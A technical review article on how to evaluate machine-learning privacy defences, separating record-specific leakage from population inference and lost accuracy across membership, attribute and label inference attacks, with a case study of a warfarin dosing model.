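# Separating attack success from model accuracy when evaluating privacy defences

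## What an inference attack measures, and how a worse model can look safer

A privacy defence is a change to a model's training, or to a data release, that is meant to reduce what outsiders can learn about the people whose data was used. Researchers usually test a defence with an inference attack, which is an attempt to learn something about a person's data from the model or the release. They run the attack once without the defence and once with it, then report how much the attack's success fell.

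Attack success may fall because the model has stopped leaking individual records, or because it has become worse at its task. A worse model makes everything people do with it work less well, including attacks. Researchers call a model's quality at its task its utility, and mostly measure it as accuracy on test data (examples that the developer held back from training). Many defences lower attack success and utility together, and it is then hard to tell from the fall in attack success alone whether the model leaks less.

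### Four kinds of attack

A hospital might train a model on its patients' records to predict which operation a patient will have. In membership inference, the attacker has a person's record and guesses whether it was in the training data. A correct yes reveals that the person was a patient there. In attribute inference, the attacker has most of a record and guesses a missing value, such as the patient's ethnicity. Label inference is attribute inference in which the missing value is what the model predicts, here the operation. In reconstruction, the attacker rebuilds whole records, for instance by working out a row for each patient from published tables of totals.

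Membership inference gets most of the attention, although it sounds like the mildest of these attacks. It is simple to run, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that attackers can use it as a building block for extracting the data itself. The harm it does alone depends on the dataset. Membership reveals a diagnosis if the dataset covers HIV patients, but very little if it contains handwritten digits.

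### Scoring an attack

The simplest score is accuracy. The researcher shows the attacker equal numbers of members and non-members and counts the correct guesses, so random guessing scores about 50%. Many papers convert this into an "advantage", which is attack success minus some reference. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines membership advantage as the true-positive rate (the share of members the attacker correctly flags) minus the false-positive rate (the share of non-members the attacker wrongly flags). With equal numbers of each, this equals twice the accuracy minus one, so an attack that is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 20 percentage points. Other papers use the same word but subtract a different reference, so an advantage is hard to interpret without knowing its reference.

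Most attacks produce a score for each record, and the attacker picks a cut-off. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the cut-off moves from strict to lax. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, and guessing again gives 50%.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues against judging attacks by accuracy or AUC, because both are averages. Suppose one attack identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, while another is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same accuracy, but the first is a serious privacy breach and the second is close to worthless.

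Carlini and colleagues tested the loss attack, which flags a record as a member when the model's error on it is low. Against an image classifier with 92% test accuracy, the attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest error, where the attacker should be most confident, the guess of "member" was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest error, "non-member" was right every time. The attack was therefore good at identifying non-members but almost useless for identifying members. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. This is the share of members the attacker identifies while wrongly flagging one non-member in a thousand. At that false-positive rate, the loss attack identified 0% of members and their own likelihood-ratio attack identified 8.4%, though its accuracy was only about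 four points higher.

A further score is precision, the share of the attacker's accusations that are true. It depends on how rare members are. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, use a version with the share of members, p, written in:

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. With a TPR of 8.4% and an FPR of 0.1%, precision is about 99% if half the candidates are members. If a tenth are, it drops to about 90%, below the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require before they count an attack as a real threat. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, fewer than half of those the attack labels as members really are. This drop in precision when members are rare is a large part of why Jebreel and colleagues think the field overstates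 the danger. Carlini and colleagues prefer to report TPR and FPR because p, the fraction of candidates who are members, is usually unknown, which is also a fair point.

Researchers often score attribute inference attacks by the precision of their most confident guesses. The attacker ranks the candidates by how likely each is to have the sensitive value and names, say, the top hundred, and the researcher counts how many really have it. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) scores attacks this way because the rare value is usually the damaging one, and an average over everybody hides how well the attack finds it.

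Even the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is an average over all members, so it can hide the few people who are most exposed. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) addresses this with canaries, which are records that the researcher plants in the training data to stand in for the most exposed ones.

### Where the leakage comes from

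A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data, and that gap is enough for membership inference. Yeom and colleagues proved that if an attacker guesses "member" whenever the model classifies a record correctly, the attack's advantage (its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate) equals the model's training accuracy minus its test accuracy. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, ran this attack on a classifier for Purchase100, a set of shopping records sorted into 100 purchase styles. The classifier got 99.8% of its training records right and 80.9% of its test records. The attack's accuracy was 59.5%, which is above the 50% expected from guessing by about half of that gap.

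A defence that closes the gap will defeat this crude attack but may not defeat a better one. Carlini and colleagues found models with identical gaps where one was 100 times more vulnerable than another, measured by true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Yeom and colleagues built a training procedure that deliberately hides information about membership in the model's responses to secret queries. The model generalises almost as well as one trained normally, but an attacker who has the keys can identify who was in the training set almost perfectly.

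Overfitting describes a model's average behaviour, whereas memorisation means that the model's output on a particular record changes a lot because that record was in the training data. Unusual records tend to be memorised more. When Carlini and colleagues added mislabelled images to a training set, it was far easier to detect that those images had been used in training than it was for ordinary ones. NIST cites theoretical work by Feldman showing that some memorisation is necessary for close to the best possible accuracy. If that holds for a given task, no defence can remove all memorisation without losing accuracy.

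Differential privacy (DP) is the standard formal limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. A training procedure satisfies it if, for any two datasets that differ in a single record, the probability of any set of outcomes under one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability under the other. A smaller epsilon (ε) gives a stronger guarantee. This pure form of DP also limits an attacker's true-positive rate to e^ε times the false-positive rate. At an epsilon of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attacker can identify more than about 0.27% of members. At an epsilon of 7 and the same false-positive rate, the limit exceeds 100% and so has no effect. Large values are still common in practice, and the US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release.

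The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps, each based on a small batch of examples. DP-SGD limits how much any one example can contribute to a step and then adds random noise. The noise obscures general patterns as well as details specific to individual examples, and the loss of accuracy can be severe. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025), DP-SGD reduced one network's test accuracy from 87.54% to 61.21%.

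Many of the stronger attacks rely on shadow models. The attacker trains these on similar data, some with the target record and some without it, then checks which group the real model resembles.

### Splitting an attack's success in two

If an attacker correctly guesses a missing attribute for 78% of the people in the training data, that accuracy alone doesn't show whether anything leaked. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) gives the example of an attack that predicts people's sex from an anonymised table of professions and is right 98% of the time. If the targets are construction workers, 98% of whom are men, the attacker can achieve this by guessing "male" every time. The result looks like a serious leak against a reference of 50%, but the correct reference is 98%, so nothing has leaked.

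Two references do the work. A model-blind baseline is an attack that uses outside knowledge only and never looks at the model or release. A non-member baseline is the same attack, with the model, run on people whose records were not in the training data. Write M for success on members, N for success on non-members and B for the model-blind baseline. Then

M − B = (M − N) + (N − B)

The left side is everything the attacker gained from having the model. M − N is record-specific leakage, the part that exists because this person's record was used. N − B is population inference, what the attacker learned about the person from general patterns and would have learned even without that person's record in the data.

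The choice of reference has caused confusion. For attribute inference, Yeom and colleagues mainly use M − N, the attack's success rate on members minus its success rate on non-members. Their alternative, M − B, replaces N with the success rate of the best guess made without the model. They set it aside because a more accurate model would appear more dangerous even if it had only learned a general trend. However, an attacker could inflate M − N by deliberately guessing badly on people who look like non-members. Yeom and colleagues answer that an attacker who can do this must be able to tell members from non-members, which is already a leak.

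Here is an invented example. An attacker guesses a yes-or-no attribute, and a developer then applies a defence.

| Invented figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model-blind baseline (B) | 60% | 60% |
| Success on non-members (N) | 72% | 62% |
| Success on members (M) | 78% | 68% |
| Population inference (N − B) | 12 points | 2 points |
| Record-specific leakage (M − N) | 6 points | 6 points |

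The attack's success rate on members fell by ten points, and a paper that reported only that row would call the defence effective. But the whole drop came from population inference, so being in the training data exposes people exactly as much as it did before. Suppose a second defence left the rate for non-members at 72% and lowered the rate for members to 73%. The rate for members would fall by only five points, but the defence would remove five of the six points of record-specific leakage.

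M − N is a small difference between two large numbers, so estimating it takes a fairly large sample. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the six-point difference in this example has a standard error of about two points.

The choice of baseline is debatable. Instead of running the attack on non-members, Francis and Wagner would remove the target person from the original data and use any good predictor on what remains to set the baseline, because they argue that a weak baseline makes harmless inference look like a breach. If such a predictor reached 72% here, the defended model would pass their test, since its 68% is lower. This is a reasonable way to judge whether the release gives an attacker more information than good population data would. It doesn't settle whether the defence stopped the model from leaking individual records, and on these figures the defence did not.

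People also disagree about whether population inference is a privacy harm. Yeom and colleagues attribute it to patterns that exist in the world anyway, and Francis and Wagner hold that a dataset cannot violate the privacy of somebody who isn't in it. Jayaraman and Evans object that this only works if the attacker already knows the patterns. When the underlying data are not public, an attacker can learn something from a model that hurts members and non-members alike. They seem right, but this is a different harm with a different remedy. Differential privacy doesn't limit it, because differential privacy protects individual records. When population inference falls after a developer switches to DP-SGD, the most likely reason is that the noise has damaged the model.

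### How lost accuracy lowers the score

In attribute and label inference, the attack is itself a prediction. A typical attribute attack fills in the missing attribute with each possible value, runs the model on each completed record, and compares the output with what is already known about the person's real outcome. The attacker guesses the value that brings the output closest to that outcome, after weighting each value by how common it is. As the model becomes less accurate, the comparison carries less information, until the attacker is relying only on the weights, which come from outside knowledge. Attack success then falls to the model-blind baseline, B, even if the defence has done nothing to protect individual records. In label inference, the attacker can simply use the model's prediction as the guess, so lower accuracy reduces attack success directly. Evaluators can detect the problem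 in both cases by measuring attack success on non-members, because a worse model predicts worse for everybody.

Subtracting a model-blind baseline doesn't solve this problem for membership inference. In the set-up of Yeom and colleagues, members and non-members come from the same population, so an attacker without the model can do no better than 50%. (Some benchmarks break this condition, which lets an attacker do well without the model.) The whole advantage over chance is therefore record-specific leakage, and when it falls, leakage on that measure has fallen. A model that returns the same answer to every query reveals nobody's membership, but it is also useless.

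To judge how much accuracy a defence gives up for the privacy it provides, Song and Mittal proposed comparing it with early stopping, which means halting ordinary training sooner. A model usually becomes both more accurate and more exposed as training goes on, so stopping early trades some accuracy for some privacy with no extra effort. They tried this comparison on adversarial regularisation, a defence in which the developer trains an attacker alongside the model and penalises the model whenever that attacker succeeds. They saved a copy of the undefended model after every pass through the data and picked the one whose accuracy was closest to the defended model's.

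| Purchase100 classifier | Test accuracy | Best threshold attack, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.9% | 67.1% |
| Adversarial regularisation | 76.6% | 59.5% |
| Early stopping | 76.4% | 59.2% |

The defence and early stopping each cut attack success by more than seven points. On a second dataset of Texas hospital records, early stopping kept 1.5 points more test accuracy than the defence but left attack success 0.9 points higher, which is close to a tie. An accuracy-matched comparison tunes each defence to about the same test accuracy before comparing them. Aerni and colleagues apply the same rule with DP-SGD as the baseline.

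Even when models are matched for accuracy, the evaluation needs a strong attack. The original evaluation of adversarial regularisation reported 51.6% attack accuracy on Purchase100, near chance, because it relied on a neural-network attacker that did poorly against the defended model. Song and Mittal got 59.5% on the same defended classifier with simple thresholds on the model's confidence. They also recommend adaptive attacks, which the researcher redesigns with full knowledge of the defence. MemGuard, another defence they tested, adds noise to a model's confidence scores and never changes the predicted class, so the model's accuracy stays the same. But an attack that guesses "member" after every correct classification needs only the predicted class, and on a set of location records it was right 68.7% of the time with or without MemGuard. MemGuard's original evaluation had reported 50.1%.

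Jebreel and colleagues count a model as competitive only if its test accuracy is within 5% of the best available, because nobody would deploy a worse one and so nobody would get to attack it. If 80.9% were the best available on Purchase100, the defended classifier at 76.6% would fall just outside this cut-off. The cut-off matters for defences because more accurate models are often easier to attack, as was clearly the case across the many classifiers that Carlini and colleagues trained on one image dataset. A ranking of defences that ignores accuracy will therefore tend to put some of the least accurate models near the top.

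## Label inference: when the attack's score is the model's own accuracy

To predict who will click on an ad, an advertising network trains a model on past displays. It already knows the features of each display, such as the product and the advertiser. The sensitive part is the label, which records whether the person clicked. Label differential privacy (label DP) adapts differential privacy to this situation by treating the features as public and applying the same e^ε limit to two datasets that differ only in one person's label.

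The oldest method is randomised response. For yes-or-no labels, the developer flips each label before training with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27% at an epsilon of 1 and 47.5% at 0.1. LP-1ST is a version of randomised response that can use a prior, a rough guess at each record's label, to confine the noise to likely labels. Malek, Mironov and colleagues (2021) introduced two alternatives in *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy*. PATE-FM trains many "teacher" models on separate portions of the labels, adds noise to their votes and trains a final model on the winning answers. ALIBI adds noise to each label once, then uses the model's predictions to keep refining its estimate of the true label during training.

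### The simple prediction attack

Anyone who has the model and the public features can run the model on the training records and use its predictions to guess the secret labels. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, call this the simple prediction attack. Its accuracy is, by definition, the model's training accuracy. They ran it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

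| Method | Test accuracy, ε = 1 | Attack accuracy, ε = 1 | Test accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Attack accuracy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-1ST, no prior | 61.5% | 61.9% | 15.5% | 15.8% |
| LP-1ST, out-of-domain prior | 89.5% | 89.8% | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| PATE-FM | 92.4% | 92.1% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| ALIBI | 67.5% | 69.6% | 13.6% | 13.9% |

Tightening PATE-FM's epsilon from 1 to 0.1 cut the attack's accuracy from 92.1% to 18.6%, but test accuracy fell just as far. The model never saw the test images in training, so test accuracy is the non-member baseline for this attack. At both settings the attack does no better on members than on non-members, so it detects no record-specific leakage before or after, and its lower score is due entirely to the model's lost accuracy. A paper that reported only attack accuracy could present this fall as a privacy gain.

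The out-of-domain prior comes from a model trained on other images. With it, LP-1ST keeps 87.6% test accuracy at an epsilon of 0.1, and the attack is right 86.9% of the time. PATE-FM looks far safer by attack accuracy at that setting, although both methods have the same epsilon. At this epsilon, plain randomised response over ten classes would keep the true label only 10.9% of the time, compared with 10% for a random draw. The classifier's accuracy must therefore come almost entirely from general patterns in images, and very little from any one person's label.

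### Why no epsilon can cap the attack's accuracy

Wu and colleagues proved, for two kinds of attacker, that the privacy parameters alone cannot guarantee a ceiling below 100% on the attack's score for every dataset and every attacker, even when epsilon is small.

Suppose the attacker already knows how labels depend on features, perhaps from similar data of their own. If the features fully determine the label, this attacker gets every label right without looking at the model, so epsilon has no effect on the attack's accuracy.

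An attacker without that knowledge can get it from the model. Take n records, half with the feature +1 and half with −1, where the label always equals the feature. The developer applies randomised response to the labels, and the model predicts whichever noisy label is in the majority among records with the same feature. For any epsilon above zero, each noisy label is right slightly more often than it is wrong, so with enough records the majority is almost certain to be right. The attack's expected accuracy is at least

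1 − 2 exp(−(e^ε/(e^ε + 1) − ½)² n)

At an epsilon of 0.1, each noisy label is right only 52.5% of the time, but about 8,500 records are enough to guarantee 99% accuracy. Changing one person's label would almost never change the majority, so the model reveals almost nothing about that label in particular. The attacker learns the rule that connects features to labels, which is population inference.

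### Advantage over the Bayes classifier

Wu and colleagues therefore measure the attack against the Bayes classifier, which picks the most probable label in the population for each set of features. Nobody who hasn't seen the training labels can do better on average, so any accuracy above this level must come from those labels. Their advantage is the attack's accuracy minus the Bayes classifier's accuracy. (Yeom and colleagues' attribute advantage, from the previous section, subtracts success on non-members instead.) For pure label DP, they prove that

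advantage ≤ 1 − 2/(1 + e^ε)

This gives about 0.05 at an epsilon of 0.1, 0.46 at 1 and 0.76 at 2.

The proof starts by replacing one person's label with a fixed value before training. The attacker's guess about that person then cannot depend on the real label, so it does no better than the Bayes classifier. Label DP limits the effect of a single label, so restoring the real one can change the probability of any outcome by at most 1 − 2/(1 + e^ε), and the attacker's accuracy can rise by no more than that. The proof assumes that each person's label is independent of other people's labels and features, given that person's own features. Two people in one household who click on the same ads would break this assumption.

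For a yes-or-no label, the bound stops being useful at an epsilon of about 1.1, where it passes 0.5. The Bayes classifier is right at least half the time, so no advantage can exceed 0.5.

The baseline also assumes that the attacker has the features. Without them, the best blind guess on CIFAR-10 is right 10% of the time. Wu and colleagues point out that label DP can't keep an attacker's accuracy near that level, because the model may leak the features too. Ordinary differential privacy can keep it there. Another assumption is that the features don't depend on the labels, as they would if an advertising profile listed the shops someone visited after clicking an ad. *Label Differential Privacy and Private Training Data Release* (Busa-Fekete et al., 2023) showed that when features do depend on labels, adding noise to the labels can give an arbitrarily weak guarantee.

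### A 97% accurate attack with negative advantage

Wu and colleagues used a million ad displays from logs published by the advertising company Criteo, and about 97% of them had no click. At an epsilon of 2, the simple prediction attack recovered about 97% of the training labels because the model predicted "no click" for nearly every display. Guessing "no click" every time would recover about as many labels without a model.

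To correct for this, they switched to a weighted score in which clicks and non-clicks count equally, so that always guessing "no click" earns 50%. They put the Bayes classifier at 67.6% on this score. The attack was only slightly above that at an epsilon of 8, and below it at 2, so its advantage was negative. (The 97% is plain accuracy and the negative advantage uses the weighted score, so the two figures aren't on one scale.)

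I would be wary of reading a negative advantage as strong protection.

 

An attacker who can see the model can always ignore it, so the best possible attacker never has an advantage below zero. A negative figure means this particular attack did worse than an attacker with a good model of their own, and here the label-private models were poor. Wu and colleagues measured their quality by log loss, a penalty for wrong predictions that grows with the model's confidence. Predicting a 3% chance of a click for everybody scores 0.135, and no label-private model beat that at an epsilon of 2 or below. LP-1ST scored 0.204 at 2 and 0.651 at 0.1, while predicting 50% for everybody would score 0.693. Much of the negative advantage therefore comes, again, from lost accuracy.

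The Bayes baseline can even hide leakage when a model is poor. On CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 1, the attack on ALIBI was right 69.6% of the time. The best classifier in the same experiment reached 92.4% on test images, so the Bayes classifier's accuracy must be about that or higher, and the attack's advantage over it is roughly −23 points or lower. But comparing members with non-members shows a small sign of record-specific leakage, because the attack did 2.1 points better on ALIBI's training images than on its test images.

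### When nobody knows the best classifier

Outside simulations, the Bayes classifier is unknown. For Criteo, Wu and colleagues used the highest weighted test score among all the models they trained. A real classifier can at best match the Bayes classifier, so this estimate is probably too low, which would overstate the measured advantage by the same amount. A better estimate would make the negative advantages on Criteo more negative, so their sign would not change.

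The same error matters more when the label-private model is accurate. Suppose the Bayes classifier would be right 95% of the time, the evaluator's best model manages 80%, and a new label-private model gets 94% on training and test records alike. The estimated advantage is 14 points, none of which is leakage. Running the attack on test records would reveal the mistake without an estimate of the Bayes classifier.

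Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks*, audit the released labels themselves instead of a trained model. Their additive reconstruction advantage is the success of the best attacker who has the features and the release, minus the success of the best attacker who has only the features. Both attackers play optimally, so it cannot be negative. For randomised response with a yes-or-no label, let η be the probability of a yes given the person's features, and let π = 1/(1 + e^ε) be the chance of a flip. The advantage for that person is

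min(η, 1 − η) − π, if η lies between π and 1 − π, and 0 otherwise

At an epsilon of 1, π is about 0.27. If someone's features imply a 3% chance of clicking, a noisy "yes" raises the attacker's estimate only to about 8%, so the guess stays "no" and the advantage is zero. For someone with a 50% chance, the advantage is 23 percentage points. Averaged over one of the paper's datasets, the advantage was 0.00095, far below the general bound of 0.46, which must hold for every population.

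This average can miss serious exposure, so Busa-Fekete and colleagues add a multiplicative advantage, the change in the log-odds of a label after the attacker sees the release. Randomised response can change it by at most epsilon. Label aggregation, which publishes only the share of positive labels in each small group, has no such limit. With a 3% click rate and groups of eight, about 78% of groups contain no click, and a published share of zero reveals all eight labels with certainty. This barely raises the additive measure because the attacker would have guessed "no click" anyway.

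They also compared the methods on a physics dataset, using settings that gave roughly equal model AUC. Randomised response and aggregation had similar additive advantages, but aggregation had many more extreme multiplicative ones. Across their experiments, the differentially private methods matched or beat plain aggregation.

All of this depends on estimates of η, which for real data come from an unprotected classifier. An underconfident classifier places too many people near 50% and overstates the advantage, while an overconfident one understates it. Busa-Fekete and colleagues warn that the estimates also fail when the attacker has significant side information or when several releases use the same data.

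### Fixing the baseline by design

An evaluator can avoid estimating the Bayes classifier by setting up a guessing game with a known baseline. Malek and colleagues gave 1,000 training images random wrong labels as canaries. For each one, the attacker chose between the wrong label used in training and another random wrong label. General knowledge about images doesn't help here, so the baseline is 50% however accurate the model is. They also tuned PATE-FM and ALIBI to similar test accuracy before comparing them on CIFAR-100.

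| Method | Test accuracy | Proven epsilon | Epsilon estimated from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATE-FM | 69.9% | 715 | 0.4–1.0 |
| ALIBI | 71.4% | 6.3 | 2.8–3.5 |

PATE-FM has by far the worse guarantee but seems to memorise fewer labels, so its proven epsilon is probably very loose. Malek and colleagues caution that a stronger attack could raise the estimates, so these estimates don't replace a proof.

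Planting canaries means changing the training data, which is awkward for a company with a large production system. Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2025), in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, don't change the data. After training, they toss a coin for each record to decide whether to show the attacker the real label or a fake one drawn from the predictions of a reference model trained on separate data. The attacker then guesses whether the label is real. If the fakes are as plausible as the real labels, an attacker without the audited model is right 50% of the time on every record, including those whose labels are easy to predict. The attacker's success then gives an estimated lower bound on epsilon. The method also works for complex training procedures, whereas Busa-Fekete and colleagues' approach needs the probability of each release given each label, which is only practical to calculate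 for simple ones.

Their CIFAR-10 results at a guaranteed epsilon of 1 are below.

| Method | Test accuracy | Audited epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| LP-1ST, no prior | 60.4% | 0.43 |
| ALIBI | 66.9% | 0.67 |
| PATE-FM | 91.3% | 0.79 |
| LP-1ST, out-of-domain prior | 87.9% | 0.90 |

All four values are below 1, as the guarantee requires, but the two least accurate models also have the two lowest values. Those models may have memorised less, or the more accurate models may be better at telling real labels from fake ones. The attack compares the audited model's confidence in a label with the reference model's. If the audited model is the better classifier, it can give an implausible fake label lower confidence without having memorised the real one, and the audit counts that as leakage.

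Kalemaj and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the reference model's error overstates leakage. Their theorem allows for a gap between the fake and real label distributions, but on synthetic data, allowing a gap of just 0.01 pushed the measured epsilon close to zero. They recommend assuming no gap when the reference is the best model available. This requires the same judgement about the reference model that Wu and colleagues had to make about the Bayes classifier.

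### Label inference between companies

In vertical federated learning, two organisations train one model together without pooling their data. One holds the features and runs the lower layers, while the other holds the labels and runs the upper layers. The feature holder may try to infer the labels from the lower layers' outputs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, argue that these attacks succeed mainly because features and labels are naturally aligned. To test this, they regrouped the labels into fewer classes while keeping the joint model's accuracy nearly constant. When the task changed from recognising handwritten digits to telling odd from even, the score of an attack that clusters the lower layers' outputs fell from 85.5% to 17.0%.

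Most of that collapse comes from the scoring. Liu and colleagues divide the attack's accuracy by chance on the new task (50%) and multiply by chance on the old one (10%), so a perfect attack on odd and even digits would score only 20%. A score of 17.0% means the attacker got 85% of the labels right. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) instead uses (success − prior)/(1 − prior), which always gives a perfect attack a score of 1. With chance as the prior, the attack's score falls moderately, from 0.84 to 0.70. On photographs of house numbers, however, the attack did fall to chance.

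Liu and colleagues propose giving the feature holder fewer layers as a defence. On the house numbers, moving the split by three layers cut the clustering attack's score from 73.0% to 20.5%, while the joint model stayed about 90% accurate, so lost accuracy can't explain the fall. But they still compare the attack with random guessing. The feature holder could train its own classifier on its features and a few known labels, and moving the split would not prevent that.

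## The warfarin dosing model: how the choice of baseline changed the finding

Warfarin, a blood thinner that doctors prescribe to prevent strokes, is very hard to dose. Too little leaves the patient at risk of clots, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Researchers have therefore built models that recommend a starting dose from a patient's genes, age, weight and medical history. They often publish the model but keep the patient records private.

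Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, tested whether an attacker could run a warfarin dosing model backwards to work out a patient's genes from the dose. They concluded that the model was a privacy risk, and that differential privacy removed the risk only at settings that would injure patients. In 2025, Francis and Wagner used numbers from the same study to argue that the model had posed no real risk.

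### Running the model backwards

The data came from a consortium that gathered the records of warfarin patients at 21 sites in nine countries. The records are public and contain no identifying details, so Fredrikson and colleagues used them as a stand-in for data that a hospital would have to protect. They fitted a linear regression to 2,644 patients and kept another 853 out of training. The regression predicts a patient's stable dose, the dose that keeps the blood clotting at the right speed.

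The attacker wants to know the target's VKORC1 or CYP2C9 genotype and already knows the target's stable dose, which is itself a piece of medical information. The attacker also knows either the target's age, race, height and weight, or everything in the record except the genes. Researchers commonly publish the other things the attack needs, which are the frequency of each attribute value and the typical size of the model's errors. The attack has four steps:

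1. Write out every possible record that fits what the attacker knows, trying each genotype and each value of anything else that is unknown.
2. Run the model on each record to get a predicted dose.
3. Weight each record by how common its values are, and by how likely the patient's real dose would be if the model's prediction had its usual error.
4. Add up the weights for each genotype and guess the heaviest.

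Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts 5 mg a day for someone of the target's age and weight with the G/G form of VKORC1, 4 mg with A/G and 3 mg with A/A. The target takes 3.1 mg. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 mg and 36%, 34% and 30% of patients have the three forms respectively, the attacker calculates probabilities of about 10%, 39% and 51%, and guesses A/A.

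In the real data, the most common form of VKORC1 accounts for 36% of patients, so always guessing it is right 36% of the time. The attack was right up to 58% of the time, a gain of 22 percentage points. Fredrikson and colleagues also trained a model directly to predict VKORC1, and it beat the attack by only about five points. They took this small gap as a sign of how much the dosing model reveals. For CYP2C9, about 75% of patients have the most common form, and neither the attack nor the model trained to predict it could beat always guessing that form.

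Fredrikson and colleagues then ran the same attack on the 853 held-out patients. It was three points less accurate than on the training patients for VKORC1, and 1.5 points less accurate for CYP2C9. (Their introduction gives the VKORC1 gap as 4%, which matches their result for AUC, not accuracy.) With groups of this size, a three-point gap has a standard error of about two points, so a single split of the data can't settle whether it is real. They repeated the comparison over 100 splits and found that the attack did better on training patients on average, with a p-value below 0.01. The splits reuse the same patients, so that p-value may overstate the certainty, but a small real gap seems likely. They described it as a leak of information specifically about the training patients.

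### Adding enough noise to stop the attack

Fredrikson and colleagues made the dosing model differentially private in two ways. The functional mechanism adds noise to the function that the regression minimises, which produces a private dosing formula. The private histogram method sorts patients into broad categories, adds noise to the counts and generates an artificial dataset that anyone can use to fit a dosing model. They tested both at epsilons of 0.25, 1, 5, 20 and 100.

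Fredrikson and colleagues measured the effect of the noise by simulating a clinical trial, rather than by the usual comparison of prediction errors, because an error in the starting dose may not matter much if doctors soon correct it. They drew patients from the held-out group and simulated each one's blood clotting for 90 days, using a published model of how the body responds to warfarin. One arm of the trial started everybody on 10 mg a day, which was standard practice. The second used the ordinary genetic model to choose the starting dose, and the third used a private version of it. The dosing models directly affected only the first week's doses, because from day 8 every arm followed the same adjustment rules. They then converted the simulated clotting measurements into risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

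| Epsilon | Attack on VKORC1, private regression | Simulated patients, compared with the fixed dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or below | No better on training patients than on held-out ones; 5 points above the 36% baseline at an epsilon of 1 | Higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death |
| 5 | Better on training patients than on held-out ones | Higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death |
| 20 or above | Close to the attack on the undefended model | Lower risk of stroke and death; no significant change in bleeding |

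At an epsilon of 5 or below, the risk of death or another bad outcome rose to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the fixed dose. No setting both stopped the attack and helped patients. Because the fixed dose reveals nothing about any individual, giving everyone 10 mg would be better for both privacy and health than using the private model at these settings.

The histogram method protected training patients even less. At every epsilon, the attack's AUC was 3.9 to 5.9 points higher on training patients than on held-out ones, compared with 3.7 points for an ordinary regression with no protection. Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that two releases with the same epsilon can expose patients to very different degrees.

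The patients in this study were simulated, and randomised trials had not yet shown that genetic information improves warfarin dosing in real patients. The finding that no epsilon works is also based on only two algorithms from the early 2010s and a training set of 2,644 people. The noise needed for a given epsilon harms a model less when there are more records, so a much larger study might have found a usable setting.

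### Twenty-two points or three

Francis and Wagner object that the 36% baseline uses only the overall frequency of each genotype. The attacker also knows other things about the patient, such as race, and VKORC1 variants are far more common in some populations than in others. The held-out patients provide a better baseline, which reduces the gain from 22 points to three. In an earlier paper, *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024), they called the remaining three points negligible and said that the attack should not count as a vulnerability.

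Both figures are in the original study, and they fit the split between population inference and record-specific leakage. The attack succeeded for 58% of training-set members and therefore about 55% of non-members, compared with 36% for a baseline that did not use the model. The attack's success against the private regression at an epsilon of 1 can be split in roughly the same way.

| VKORC1, approximate | No defence | Epsilon of 1 |
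|---|---|---|
| Model-blind baseline | 36% | 36% |
| Success on non-members | 55% | 41% |
| Success on members | 58% | 41% |
| Population inference | 19 points | 5 points |
| Record-specific leakage | 3 points | about 0 |

The defence lowered the attack's success on members by about 17 points. About three of those points came from closing the gap between members and non-members. The other 14 or so came from weakening the link between genes and dose, which the model needs to recommend good doses. So most of the apparent gain in privacy came from the same loss of accuracy that harmed the simulated patients.

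Francis and Wagner are right to criticise the headline figure, but they go too far in dismissing the three-point gap. They write that Fredrikson and colleagues ran the attack on held-out patients without recognising that this gave a better baseline. That is true of the headline claim, but Fredrikson and colleagues did identify the gap as leakage about training patients and checked that it persisted across splits. The gap is also an average over all patients, and a few with unusual records could be much more exposed. Francis and Wagner make the same complaint about averages elsewhere in their 2025 paper.

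They would also go further than the held-out baseline by letting any good predictor set the baseline. The purpose-built VKORC1 model was about five points more accurate than the attack, so by that standard the attack gained nothing, and the comparison that Fredrikson and colleagues offered as evidence of danger becomes evidence that the dosing model is harmless. This is only suggestive, because the predictor should not have seen the target's record, and Fredrikson and colleagues fitted the VKORC1 model to the same consortium's data.

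### Making the gap a formal measure

Two of the warfarin study's researchers, Matt Fredrikson and Somesh Jha, later worked with Yeom and colleagues on the paper that formally defined attribute advantage. This measure is the attack's success rate on members minus its success rate on non-members.

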